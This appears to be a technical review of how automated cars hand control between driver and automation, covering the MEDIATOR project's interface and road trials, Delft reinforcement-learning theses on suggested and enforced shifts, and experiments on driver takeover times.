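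The interface grouped these modes under three names, Manual, Assisted and Piloted. In *Guidelines safe HMI design*, van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues (2023) argue that drivers should not have to learn six combinations of technology and responsibility. They kept Manual separate because people still think of cars as either having automation or not, and may switch between cars with and without it. Early trials and a workshop with government and vehicle-approval authorities supported having as few selectable modes as possible, so standby and time to sleep became one choice. The cabin lights glow amber in Assisted driving, to draw attention, and a dimmer purple in Piloted driving.

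As a result, the system switches between standby and time to sleep by itself. The upward change is enforced, whereas SAE describes no upward change initiated by the automation. The driver has approved Piloted driving, but not the deeper mode specifically. If she misses the upward change, she stays more alert than necessary. Missing the change back down would be much worse, because she would have seconds to respond when she thinks she has minutes. The lights turn from dark purple to bright purple, and the car also alerts her before the change.

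### One sequence for every transfer

Every transfer of control, in either direction, follows the same sequence of three signals so that drivers can learn it quickly. The first signal announces the change, the second is more insistent, and the third coincides with the change. The intervals between the signals vary, as do the signals' strength and whether they use light, sound or touch.

In one test car, signals 30, 10 and 3 seconds before the end of automation worked well for a planned takeover, although only in a fixed scenario. Another car recalculated the intervals as its speed changed. Van Grondelle and colleagues found no timing that suited everyone.

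During both intervals, the system keeps monitoring the driver. If she is not fit, the next signal comes sooner and may be stronger. If she remains unfit, the system takes corrective action. A driver who is ready can end the sequence early by changing the mode.

Because the system uses one sequence for everything, an offer made for comfort begins much like a demand made for safety. Some participants could not tell how urgent a request was or why the car had made it. Drivers in the Italian trial wanted faster escalation in dangerous situations, which would also have made warnings easier to distinguish from the message that automation was available.

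### When the driver refuses or does not answer

Approval and veto, the two rules in the middle of Sheridan's scale, each handle a driver's silence the same way whatever the reason for it. MEDIATOR's driver monitoring could distinguish a driver who disagrees from one who cannot respond. In the design, if a fit driver does not adopt the recommended mode, a negotiation begins. If the driver is unfit, the system gives stronger signals and then takes a corrective action. For fatigue, the car first displays a message, vibrates the belt and inflates the cushion, then announces "rest required", and finally turns its lights red and tightens the belt.

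van Grondelle and colleagues reject designs in which the system alone determines who drives. People usually earn a licence once and keep full control of the car from then on, so they may not accept a car that takes this away. van Nes and colleagues lean the other way, since they want control to go to "the most capable entity" at any moment. The negotiation routine is a compromise, and van Grondelle's team compares it to a nudge: the driver keeps the choice while the car makes the safer option more attractive.

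The guidelines describe two styles of negotiation, "seductive" and "persuasive". According to their summary, the seductive style is for recommendations about comfort and the more rigorous persuasive style is for safety. If the driver keeps refusing a safety recommendation, the car may limit its own speed or acceleration. The chapter on negotiation contradicts this by assigning the persuasive style to both comfort and safety and putting the performance limits under the seductive style, next to rewards such as parking benefits. A manufacturer could not tell from the document which style to use for a tired driver. An early design study suggested that rewards work better than penalties and that drivers need to know the reason for a recommendation.

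The driver answers the system by moving the gear lever, which has Assisted and Piloted positions beside Drive. A motor blocks any mode that is unavailable. If a mode is available but the system advises against it, she has to push the lever harder to select it. Like the stiffened steering wheel that Muslim and Itoh describe, this resistance discourages an action without forbidding it. Her push is good evidence that she meant to choose the mode, but it does not show that she is fit to drive.

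In later studies, many participants said they would rather use a touchscreen than the lever. The lever sat awkwardly behind the test car's real one, and van Grondelle and colleagues also suspect that touchscreens had become more familiar since they chose the design. They didn't specifically implement or test the negotiation routine in the larger simulator and road studies. It is still unknown whether a resisting lever or a slower car would change a tired driver's mind.

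### How the project tested the system

According to CORDIS, more than 200 people took part in the project's trials. The six prototypes were two driving simulators, a virtual-reality set-up, a computer simulation and two cars. Fiorentino and colleagues report three studies on public roads.

| Study | Participants | Who controlled the car | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 ordinary drivers | A professional driver | 46 km around Turin |
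| Sweden, first study | 50 ordinary drivers, 13 of them after a night shift | A separate driver in the right-hand seat | 82 km near Linköping, driven on two days |
| Sweden, second study | 7 professional drivers | The participants, with Level 2 automation | Ten drives of about an hour each |

The Italian study and the first Swedish one used a right-hand-drive Jeep Renegade with a second, non-working steering wheel and pedals on the left. Participants sat behind these false controls and pretended that the car was automated. This let the researchers imitate modes that did not yet exist, but the participants never drove. They took over by moving a lever or touching a screen, so these two trials could not measure how well people steer or brake after a takeover.

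The first Swedish study compared the full interface with a basic one that had simple icons and sounds. Participants' ratings of usefulness, usability and trust straight after each drive did not differ significantly overall. When asked to compare the two after trying both, 71% would rather buy the full version and 66% trusted it more.

Which interface drivers found more usable depended strongly on their age. In a statistical model of the usability scores, which run from 0 to 100, the full interface's advantage was 23.4 points minus 0.63 points for each year of the driver's age. The advantage therefore disappears at about 37, and older drivers found the basic interface more usable. The participants' average age was 40, which would explain why there was no overall difference.

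### Suggested handovers

The Italian participants acted out three situations in which the system suggested a handover. They looked away from the road to simulate distraction, imagined that they were drowsy, or imagined that a text message had arrived. Each time, they then moved the lever to Piloted driving. Even when the reason was safety, the system in the trial suggested the handover and the driver approved it.

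For distraction and drowsiness, the participants liked warnings that got their attention, such as sounds and the seat belt, although some found the belt too strong. They wanted the car to act faster. For the text message, some said an offer with every incoming message would be far too frequent, and participants complained that the instrument display did not mention the message. MEDIATOR's description of this case also covers an approaching traffic jam, but the Italian trial used only the text message.

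In Sweden, a loud alarm went off while participants were in Manual mode. They could stop it only by finding and pressing a green button that kept moving around a screen. The system detected their distraction and recommended standby, which had just become available. Participants appreciated the recommendation and strongly agreed that they would use automation more if their own cars made such offers.

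That is an intention, and the comparison with the basic interface adds little evidence. With the basic interface, there was no alarm, and an experimenter asked participants to switch if they had not already done so. CORDIS lists greater use of automation among the project's observed benefits, but this part of the Swedish trial supports that claim only weakly.

The evidence on distraction is better. During the first 5 km, in Assisted driving, participants could do a visual puzzle on a screen whenever they thought it reasonable. With the full interface, they spent less total time distracted, and their longest distraction was shorter. Several features differed at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the lights and the display of remaining time.

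For tired drivers, the alerts somewhat reduced fatigue caused by the task but not fatigue caused by lack of sleep. Fatigue developed in the same way with both interfaces. The scenarios for tired drivers took place in standby, so they tested efforts to wake a driver rather than a suggested handover. Giving control to the automation whenever the driver is drowsy also has a drawback, because in standby she must be able to drive again within seconds. If she needs sleep, the handover only postpones the danger unless the time-to-sleep mode is available for long enough.

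### Planned and urgent takeovers

When the Italian car announced the planned end of Piloted driving, participants found the voice message and the central display the most useful signals. They wanted plenty of notice but also complained of too much information. Some did not understand the icon for the end of Piloted driving, a crossed-out steering wheel with one hand on it, and some could not interpret the countdown to the next mode.

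The first Swedish study included a planned change from standby to Assisted driving at the end of a rural road. This change resembles the easily missed drop from Level 3 to Level 2. Participants understood the full sequence, which gave reasons for the change, better than the basic version, and they liked it more. Later the car switched from "time to sleep" mode to standby without asking for confirmation.

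The same trial staged a sudden failure of Assisted driving just before a roundabout. Both interfaces beeped, and the full one also showed a message that the lane markings had deteriorated. The driver was already supposed to be watching the road in this mode, so this was an easier case than an urgent takeover from standby would have been. The Italian trial did not include an urgent takeover.

Muthumani and Wang ran a simulator experiment, reported by van Grondelle and colleagues, that included both planned and urgent changes between Assisted and Piloted driving. The 24 participants played a game on a touchscreen and used three interfaces: a basic one, one with lights on the windscreen and one with lights on the steering wheel. Before a planned change, the lights went out one by one to a ticking sound; in an urgent change, they pulsed red. Two thirds of the participants ranked the steering-wheel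 lights first, but the differences in usability scores were not statistically significant. A preference for a warning also does not show that people respond to it more safely.

### The complete system on the road

In the Jeep, the decision logic mostly followed a script tied to places along the route. In Sweden, an experimenter triggered the fatigue warnings by hand, based on a combination of a heart-rate estimate and the participants' own ratings. Distraction warnings were automatic, but the decision logic updated only once a second, which caused delays of up to several seconds. By the time a warning came, the driver could already be looking at the road again and not know what had triggered it.

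Only the seven professional drivers in the second Swedish study used the complete decision logic on real roads. Their car assessed the driver, the automation and the context in real time, but had a simplified interface and only Level 2 automation. Fiorentino and colleagues found the system reliable overall, except for a distraction warning that was too sensitive. The drivers looked at the system's display less as they got used to it, and some thought it would be more useful at Level 3 and above. Because there were so few participants, the researchers treat the results as exploratory.

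CORDIS nevertheless credits the system with large potential benefits, including up to 40% less distraction. It also estimates that MEDIATOR could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions outside towns in Germany in 2019 if it were 50% effective, but that effectiveness is assumed rather than measured. The project did not test how drivers adapt over months of use, when they might come to rely on the warnings and look away more. Van Nes and colleagues say the concept still needs extensive research before it can work in daily practice.

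## The Delft models: suggested and enforced shifts as separate actions

Students at Delft University of Technology built several models of MEDIATOR's decision logic for their theses in 2020 and 2021. According to TU Delft's *MEDIATOR* page, the university contributed reinforcement-learning algorithms for coordinating driver and vehicle to the project. The students' models are small enough to check by hand, and in some of them, proposing a shift and carrying it out are separate actions.

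### Decisions as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a choice that someone or something must make repeatedly while the outcome is uncertain. Vermunt (2020), in *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic*, a master's thesis, sets out its four parts:

- the states, which are the situations the car and driver can be in
- the actions available to the system
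- the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action leads from one state to another
- the rewards, which are points for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, however the car got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy earns the most reward on average over time, and the following equation defines the value of a state under it:

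V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

T is the chance of reaching state s′, R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The sum runs over every state that could come next.

Suppose the commuter's automation is about to leave its domain and she approves a suggested takeover 80% of the time. A completed takeover earns 10 points and an emergency stop loses 20 (invented figures). With time for only one suggestion, the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. With time for two, a failed first attempt leads to a state worth 4 instead of a stop, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, ignoring the small discount. The model therefore favours early suggestions without an explicit rule requiring them.

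When there are too many states to calculate the best policy directly, programmers can use reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulator and gradually comes to favour those that brought more reward. Most of the Delft students used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.

### Six actions

What should the system do when the automation becomes unfit to drive? This is the question for Bakos, in *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, a bachelor's thesis from 2021. The simulated car has only Level 0 and Level 4. At each time step the system knows eleven things:

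- the current level and the highest one available
- MEDIATOR's four time estimates, for when the driver and the automation become fit and unfit
- whether the automation has failed
- what she is doing besides driving
- whether she accepted, rejected or ignored the latest suggestion
- how risky it would be for her to drive, and for the automation to drive (two separate ratings)

It then picks one of six actions.

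| Action | Effect | Driver approval |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Whoever is driving continues | Not needed |
| Suggest Level 0 | Proposes that the driver take over, and prepares her to do so | The action asks for it |
| Suggest Level 4 | Proposes that the automation take over | The action asks for it |
| Enforce Level 0 | Gives control to the driver | Should already be there |
| Enforce Level 4 | Gives control to the automation | Should already be there |
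| Emergency stop | Stops the car at the side of the road | Not needed |

Here, "enforcing" a shift only means carrying it out, whether or not the driver has approved it. A suggestion never changes the level by itself, even if the driver accepts it. The system is meant to suggest a shift, get the driver's approval and then enforce it, which matches step 5 of Sheridan's scale. Enforcing a shift without asking belongs at step 7 or higher.

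The set of actions allows the software to enforce a shift at any time, including just after the driver has refused. Bakos wrote a set of rules by hand that requires the driver's approval, but the learned policies could acquire the right order only through their rewards.

Bakos first used simple rewards for low-risk driving and for completing the trip, and penalties for risk and accidents. The software did not learn to get the driver's approval for shifts and took many unnecessary actions, so Bakos added rewards to correct both faults. The first fault makes sense because the driver's answer has no effect on risk in this simulation. An unapproved shift to a fit driver is exactly as safe as an approved one, so safety rewards alone won't teach the software to get approval, and the designer has to add a separate reward for it.

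### Rules against learned policies

Bakos simulated a driver the thesis calls relatively agreeable, who accepts 80% of suggestions, rejects 10% and doesn't respond to 10%. The driver is always busy while the automation drives and needs five or ten time steps to get ready. After taking control, the driver can drive for 30 to 50 steps before becoming unfit. Half of the episodes include a sudden, permanent failure of the automation.

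An accident can happen only while an unfit driver or unfit automation is in control, and each such step has a 10% chance of one. The chance of an accident within ten of these steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, although Bakos considers one overwhelmingly likely.

Each policy ran for 5,000 episodes. One learned policy used a basic DQN, and the other used a DQN with two extensions.

| Result | Hand-written rules | Extended DQN | Basic DQN |
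|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in an accident | 1.28% | 2.6% | 17.88% |
| Episodes that ran to the end | 17.6% | 0.08% | 6.4% |
| Episodes that ended in an emergency stop | 81.1% | 97.3% | 75.7% |
| Enforced shifts to Level 0 that had approval | 100% | 58% | 22% |
| Enforced shifts to Level 4 that had approval | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Emergency stops that met Bakos's criteria | 100% | 57% | 81% |

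Even the best policy ended about four episodes out of five with an emergency stop by the roadside. Bakos does not report this share, but subtracting the shares of the other two possible endings gives it.

The need for approval is unlikely to explain most of these stops. Some probably followed a refusal or silence, since Bakos's criteria allow a stop when whoever is driving is almost unfit and the driver has not approved a shift. But the learned policies often skipped approval and still completed fewer trips. And even if a single failed suggestion ended an episode, the average episode would need seven or eight shifts for refusals and silence to end 81% of them (0.8⁷ is about 0.21). Few episodes could include that many, because the availability of Level 4 changes at most five times before any failure.

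Many stops in the simulation are unavoidable, whether or not the system asks the driver's permission. If the automation fails while she is busy, neither she nor the automation is fit to drive. If it fails while she is driving, she becomes unfit within 50 steps and nothing can take over from her. The thesis does not break down the stops by cause. A proper test of how much asking permission worsens the results would run the same rules again without the approval condition.

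The rules never left an unfit human in control, so all 64 of their accidents happened while unfit automation was driving. Bakos also scores 4.6% of the rules' actions as unsafe, mostly because of a flaw in the measure. It counts any suggestion of Level 0 to a driver who isn't ready, but in this model only that suggestion gets her ready. This may also explain why the learned policies had approval for more of their shifts to Level 0 than to Level 4. They had to suggest Level 0 to prepare the driver, and she approved some of those suggestions.

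Bakos finds that the extended DQN made decisions faster than the rules, averaging 2.2 steps compared with 6.0. This speed is a doubtful advantage because the policy ended nearly every trip with an emergency stop, and 43% of those stops were unjustified by Bakos's criteria.

The abstract concludes that a DQN with rewards chosen by intuition cannot learn the best policy. The discussion is more careful, noting that the rules earned more reward than the learned policies, so the rewards did favour good behaviour but training failed to produce it, even after more than 200 attempts. Bakos's poster on the project attributes the failure to the difficulty of learning long chains of decisions. Asking, waiting for a yes and only then acting is one such chain.

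### Who should have the last word

Bakos discusses whether the human or the system should make the final decision, and finds a case against each.

If the system makes the final decision, it may wrongly classify the driver as unfit and keep her from taking control. If the human makes it, the system may have to wait for someone who isn't paying attention. A Level 4 passenger may need a while to respond, but the automation can fail suddenly, and even a few more seconds of driving could be dangerous.

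Bakos's compromise is for the system to ask the driver before shifting between Levels 0 and 4, but to make emergency stops without asking. The exception covers the situation where waiting is most dangerous and where stopping does not depend on the driver's ability. But the model assumes that the driver never starts a takeover, so it cannot show what happens when she wants control and the system disagrees. Bakos leaves that question open and expects some hybrid of human and machine authority to work.

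### When the driver makes the request

Another bachelor's thesis from 2021, Latoškinas's *Reinforcement Learning approach for decision-making in driver control shifting for semi-autonomous driving*, covers the situation Bakos leaves out, in which the driver asks for a level of automation. The system can shift, suggest a different level, prepare her to drive, reject the request or do nothing.

The model numbers its four levels from 0 to 3, for Levels 0, 2, 3 and 4. It leaves out Level 1 as too similar to Level 0. The system works out the permitted level as follows:

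- The lowest safe level is 2 (Level 3) if the driver is not yet fit to drive or will become unfit within 60 seconds. Otherwise it is 0.
- The highest comfortable level is the highest one that is available now and will not leave its domain within five minutes.
- The permitted level is max(lowest safe, min(highest comfortable, requested)).
- If the lowest safe level is above the highest comfortable one, the car stays at its current level.

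Suppose the commuter is driving at Level 2 and asks for Level 0. In 40 seconds she will be too tired to drive, so the lowest safe level is 2. Level 4 is available, but the car will leave its domain in three minutes, so the highest comfortable level is also 2. She requested 0, so the permitted level is max(2, min(2, 0)) = 2. The system offers her Level 3.

Will she accept? In the model, the chance falls by 25 percentage points for each step between the level she wants and the level on offer:

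chance of acceptance = max(0, 0.8 − 0.25 × difference)

The offer is two steps from her request, so the chance is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The chance that she doesn't respond is always 0.1, which leaves 0.6 for a rejection. (The thesis prints "min" where the formula needs "max". As printed, no driver would ever accept anything.)

So the system predicts that she will turn down the safer level, and the model has no good way to handle that. Repeating the same suggestion has no effect. Rejecting her request leaves her at Level 2, where she still has to watch the road, with 40 seconds of fitness left. The system could also move the car to Level 3 against her wishes, since the shift action does not depend on her answer. The model has no emergency stop, and if the car were also about to leave the Level 3 domain, the rules above would keep it at Level 2.

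Latoškinas recognises the conflict and asks whether a larger system should force a shift to a safe level or accept a request that might be unsafe. Latoškinas doesn't answer this question in the thesis or report how often a shift had the driver's approval.

Latoškinas compared hand-written rules with a DQN over a million simulated requests. Each took place on a three-kilometre route at 100 km/h.

| Result | Hand-written rules | DQN |
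|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" requests | 1,000,000 | 999,998 |
| Unsafe shifts | 0 | 0 |
| Uncomfortable requests | 0 | 14 |
| Average time to satisfy a request | 5.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Longest time | 40 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Mistaken rejections | 0 | 6,119 |

In these figures, a request counts as satisfied once it is closed, even if the system rejected it. Software that immediately refused every driver would therefore satisfy 100% of requests, make no unsafe shifts and be faster than either policy. The design also rules out unsafe shifts, because the shift action can only choose a level that the formula permits. Latoškinas acknowledges this, but still concludes that the learned policy was "fully safe and comfortable". The results better support the finding that the DQN saved about half a second on average but made rare mistakes that the rules never made.

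### Silence and repeated suggestions

Another of the 2021 theses, Ceren Ugurlu's *Reinforcement Learning for Switching of Semiautomated Vehicles Under Uncomfortable Driving Situations*, deals with comfort. It models a system that suggests automation in traffic jams, in poor visibility and on long trips, and manual driving when the driver is in a hurry. The simulated driver accepts 80% of suggestions, rejects 10% and ignores 10%, as in Bakos's model.

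The hand-written rules distinguish silence from refusal. If the driver accepts, the car shifts. If she rejects the offer, the system drops it, and if she doesn't respond, it asks again. Her final chance of accepting, p, is therefore the 0.8 chance that she accepts at once plus the 0.1 chance that she is silent and the process starts over:

p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so p = 0.8 / 0.9, or about 89%

The remaining 11% end in refusal. Asking again after silence raises acceptance by about nine percentage points and requires only 1.1 suggestions on average. If the system also asked again after every refusal, p would be 0.8 + 0.2p, which gives 100%. Approval would then be meaningless, because every simulated driver would eventually agree.

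The calculation assumes that drivers miss suggestions at random, so a driver who misses one is as likely as any other to accept the next. If the 10% who don't respond were asleep, they would miss later suggestions too, and acceptance would remain at 80% while the system kept repeating the suggestion.

In Ugurlu's tests, the DQN resolved discomfort in 1.1 time steps on average, compared with 2.1 for the rules. Ugurlu concludes that the DQN also did well on safety, but the thesis defines an action as unsafe if it shifts to a driver or automation that isn't ready, and about a third of both policies' actions were unsafe by that definition. A different learning algorithm, A2C, reduced this to 22%, mostly by doing nothing.

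*Reinforcement Learning for Switching Control of Semi-automated Vehicles with Driver Fatigue* (Irem Uğurlu, 2021) covers a driver who gets sleepy while driving manually. The model rates sleepiness from 1 to 9, where 8 and 9 mean sleepy. According to Uğurlu's poster, the system can do nothing, try to correct the fatigue, suggest automation, shift to automation or make an emergency stop. None of these actions gives control back to the driver, which is reasonable when she is the one who needs relief. Two learning algorithms beat the hand-written rules, and A2C did worst.

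The theses therefore differ on whether learning outperforms rules. The students chose different rewards and wrote different rules to compare against, so the results are weak evidence of how the two methods compare in general.

### Finishing the trip with an unfit driver

In a later study, *Hierarchical Clustering-Based State Grouping Reinforcement Learning for Switching Decision of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ouyang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) make a stronger case for learning. They used the project's simulated environment to test what a system should do when the driver is distracted. Their method groups the possible states, for example by automation level, and trains a separate policy for a group where that improves the results.

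The two models use "enforce" differently. In Bakos's model, the system should enforce a shift only after the driver has approved it, whereas Ouyang and colleagues define enforcing as shifting directly, without asking.

The hand-written rules completed 93% of 5-kilometre trips but only about half of 30-kilometre trips, and the rest ended in emergency stops. The new method completed every trip at every length. On the 30-kilometre trips, however, it only reduced the share of driving time with an unfit driver from 28% under the rules to 26%, and it kept going in many situations where the rules would have stopped. This weakens Ouyang and colleagues' claim that the new method improves safety, because completing more trips is a good result only if the car should have continued.

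None of their measures counts how often the driver had approved a shift, so this study can't show what asking costs either.

### The simulated drivers

No real driver took part in any of these studies. The students chose the response rates, and in most of the models the chance of approval is the same for a comfortable offer and an urgent one. The 80% figure has some support, since most drivers in Muslim and colleagues' simulator approved overtaking when prompted. But those drivers were paying attention, and the car would do the overtaking. Drivers asked to put down a phone and drive might respond very differently.

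The models also assume perfect sensing. The software is given the exact number of steps left before the driver becomes unfit, which Bakos says is hard to compute in reality. Only sudden failures are unpredictable. Bakos expects the hand-written rules to "fail miserably" once the readings contain errors, and thinks a well-trained network could in theory cope better. Latoškinas makes a similar prediction. Both predictions are plausible, but neither thesis tested them, and a network with perfect information had the worst accident rate in Bakos's results.

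Students completed four of the models within a few months as bachelor's projects. These four are useful for showing what a designer has to specify, but their accident rates are not estimates for real cars.

### Planning ahead

Vermunt's approach to safety is stricter than that of the bachelor's theses. Bakos penalizes the software for risk, but enough reward elsewhere could in principle outweigh the penalty. Vermunt gives every unsafe move a cost larger than the planner's total budget, which rules the move out whatever its reward. The planner makes an emergency stop only when every alternative is forbidden.

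Vermunt also treats giving back control as one action with several stages. The system alerts the driver, asks if she is ready, and then either hands her control or gives up. Approval is part of the action, so the system could not skip it, whereas Bakos's learned policies did. Vermunt tested a simpler version, in which the system doesn't ask the driver and each attempt to change level succeeds with a certain probability.

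The planner looks 20 steps ahead. On a simulated trip of 120 steps, it woke the driver in time for the end of automation and completed the trip. A simple set of rules that looked only one step ahead had to make an emergency stop at step 47. Rules did best in Bakos's study, but those rules used forecasts of when the driver and automation would become unfit. Looking ahead probably matters more than whether the policy comes from rules or calculation.

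Vermunt's results give the clearest evidence in these models that asking the driver for a change of level can disrupt a trip. When a change might take up to five attempts, the planner made an emergency stop after 9 or 14 steps of the same trip. It stopped while it still could because it could no longer guarantee that a shift would finish in time. The problem is the slow answer, whether or not the driver would eventually agree.

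This is partly because the system always plans for the worst case. Vermunt warns that such a system might constantly call for emergency stops in real life unless its forecasts are very accurate. The planner also has full control of the level, so the driver cannot choose one during the trip. Vermunt thinks the driver should be able to, but notes that this would make planning much harder, because the system could no longer assume that its plan would be carried out.

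An earlier model from outside Delft, published by Van Wyk, Khojandi and Masoud in *Optimal switching policy between driving entities in semi-autonomous vehicles* (2020), influenced several of the theses. According to Ceren Ugurlu's summary, the paper uses a Markov decision process to reduce the expected safety cost of a trip as conditions change, and finds that switching between human and automation is beneficial on trips of any length. Bakos points out that the model takes the driver's takeover time as given, whereas the Delft models let it depend on what the driver is doing.

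### Weighing the driving modes

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes a system that repeatedly forecasts the next few seconds, for example in ten half-second intervals. It estimates the probability that the car will leave its design domain and the probability that the driver is in a bad state, such as asleep or distracted, so it doesn't need perfect forecasts. Each estimate has two thresholds, a lower one for a standard warning and a higher one for a critical warning.

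To choose between manual, automated and emergency driving, the system calculates the expected utility of each mode. This is the average of how good the outcome would be, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose manual driving is worth 10 if the driver is alert and −50 if she isn't. Automated driving is worth 8 if the car stays in its domain and −60 if it leaves, and an emergency stop is always worth −10. With these invented values, the best mode changes as follows:

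| Chance that she is alert | Chance that the car stays in its domain | Manual | Automated | Emergency stop | Best mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 4 | −5.6 | −10 | Manual |
| 70% | 80% | −8 | −5.6 | −10 | Automated |
| 50% | 50% | −20 | −26 | −10 | Emergency stop |

In the middle row, automation is risky but better than a driver who may not be alert. In the last row, stopping is the least bad choice.

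The utility calculation takes the driver's state into account but has no term for the driver's approval. A designer could include approval as part of comfort, which the utility can measure. The system could then trade approval against travel time or fuel use, so approval would carry much less weight than if it were required. If the driver does not respond to warnings and conditions become too dangerous, the system goes into emergency mode.

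Ríos Insua and colleagues also compare how well the driver drives after a takeover with how well the system expected her to drive. The system can use the difference to improve later requests. The Delft models have no such feedback, since their drivers have the same response rates however previous shifts went.

### A guarantee against a modelled driver

A formal method can prove that accidents never happen within a model, whereas a reward or a utility only makes them less likely. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025; HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems) treats shared control as a game between the automation and the driver. The automation wins if it has a strategy that avoids every unsafe state, whatever the modelled driver does. Software either finds such a strategy or shows that none exists. If none exists, the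 designers can use a more detailed model of the driver or give the automation more actions.

Their test case is a car that follows another on a single-lane road. The driver is a simulation based on psychological theories of perception and decision-making, which the method reduces to 13 states and 52 transitions. The automation has three modes:

- **Nominal:** it accepts the driver's choice of acceleration.
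- **Advisory:** when the risk is low, it gives her a hint to look again before she decides.
- **Intervention:** when the risk is high, it overrides her choice and brakes.

The automation may intervene only when there is a hazard. This protects the driver in a way that Bakos's model does not, because unnecessary intervention breaks a rule, whereas in Bakos's model it loses a few points. However, the hint prompts the driver to reconsider, and the driver never approves anything. The override lasts only until the danger has passed, so under SAE's definitions it would be closer to automatic emergency braking than to a change of level.

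The software found a strategy that kept the car from reaching the one ahead. This guarantee holds only for the simplified driver model and requires the automation to know the driver's complete mental state, which Hajnorouzi and colleagues call unrealistic in practice. They propose correcting the driver model whenever a strategy fails against the full simulation, but had not yet done so in the case study. In their printed sample of a run, the car's acceleration also differs from the driver's choice at two moments in nominal mode, when the strategy should not have changed it.

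## Experiments on how drivers respond to a request to take over

Bakos's simulated driver takes either five or ten time steps to get ready to drive. Real drivers vary much more, as researchers have found in well over a hundred experiments, mostly in simulators. Typically, a person reads or plays a game while the automation drives, until she gets a signal to take over, which researchers call a "takeover request". This is a transition demand if she has to answer it, but in some experiments she could ignore it without consequence.

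### The stages of a takeover

In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues describe what a driver does after a request to take over. She looks up, scans the road, works out what the traffic is doing and decides how to respond. She moves her hands and feet to the controls, steers or brakes, and gets the car driving steadily. These stages can overlap, so her hands may reach the wheel before she understands the situation.

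Their simulator experiment timed several of these steps. Twenty-five drivers played a game on a tablet mounted in the centre console until the seat vibrated, 12 seconds before the car would have hit a slow vehicle. These are the median times with no further help from the car:

| What the driver did | Time after the signal |
|---|---|
| Looked at the windscreen | 1.4 seconds |
| Moved the steering wheel at all | 2.0 seconds |
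| Put a hand on the wheel | 2.1 seconds |
| Began to brake, when the next lane was blocked | 3.6 seconds |
| Crossed into the next lane, when it was free | 7.0 seconds |

The first movement of the steering wheel mostly reflects the driver's hand touching it, and the researchers treat the two as equivalent measures. This touch comes less than a second after the driver looks up. If the car treated it as approval and switched off the automation immediately, she would be driving before she had time to check her mirrors.

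Researchers define takeover time in two ways, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Some measure the time until the driver is physically ready, for instance with her hands on the wheel. Others measure the time until she makes a deliberate input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. Physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. A deliberate input is better evidence that the driver has understood the situation.

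Neither definition covers how well the driver drives afterwards, so *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) separates takeover time from takeover quality. Measures of quality include how hard the driver brakes and how close she comes to a collision. Full recovery can take much longer than the driver's first input. In a vehicle safety conference paper, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers need about 15 seconds to take control after highly automated driving, and that it can be 40 seconds before they are driving steadily.

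### Takeovers without time pressure

Most experiments ask drivers to take over a few seconds before a staged emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine takeovers instead, such as those before a planned motorway exit. They expected routine takeovers to be more common in practice than emergency ones.

Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes how 26 people aged 20 to 52 used a simulator with the cabin of a Jaguar. The car travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a three-lane motorway in moderate traffic. In one automated drive the participants had no other task, and in another they read *National Geographic* while the automation was on. Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a voice message prompted them to resume control or indicated that automation was available. They switched by pressing a button on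 a tablet. Each drive included about 24 changes, half of them takeovers, so each row below covers roughly 300 changes.

| Change | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, no other task | 4.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 25.8 seconds |
| Takeover, after reading | 6.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Handover, drive without reading | 4.2 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
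| Handover, drive with reading | 4.4 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 23.2 seconds |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time. But the driver who took longest had no other task, so distraction can't be the only reason for very slow responses.

Eriksson and Stanton told participants to switch only when they felt it was safe, and nothing happened if they waited. Each request was therefore a suggested shift by the definitions used here, although the voice said "please resume control". One driver chose to take 25.8 seconds, but she might have been much faster in an emergency. Timing also stopped when the driver pressed the button, so these times do not measure how well anyone drove afterwards.

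Some drivers took more than 20 seconds to accept automation. Muslim and colleagues' simulator had a time limit of six seconds. If a car withdrew its offer that soon, it would treat some drivers as unwilling when they were only waiting for a good moment.

### What lengthens and shortens the time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison of takeover times. It covers 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

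Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and combined both in one statistical model. The first method gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because only one thing changes at a time. It produced these average differences:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
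| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and no other task* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
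| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 seconds |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

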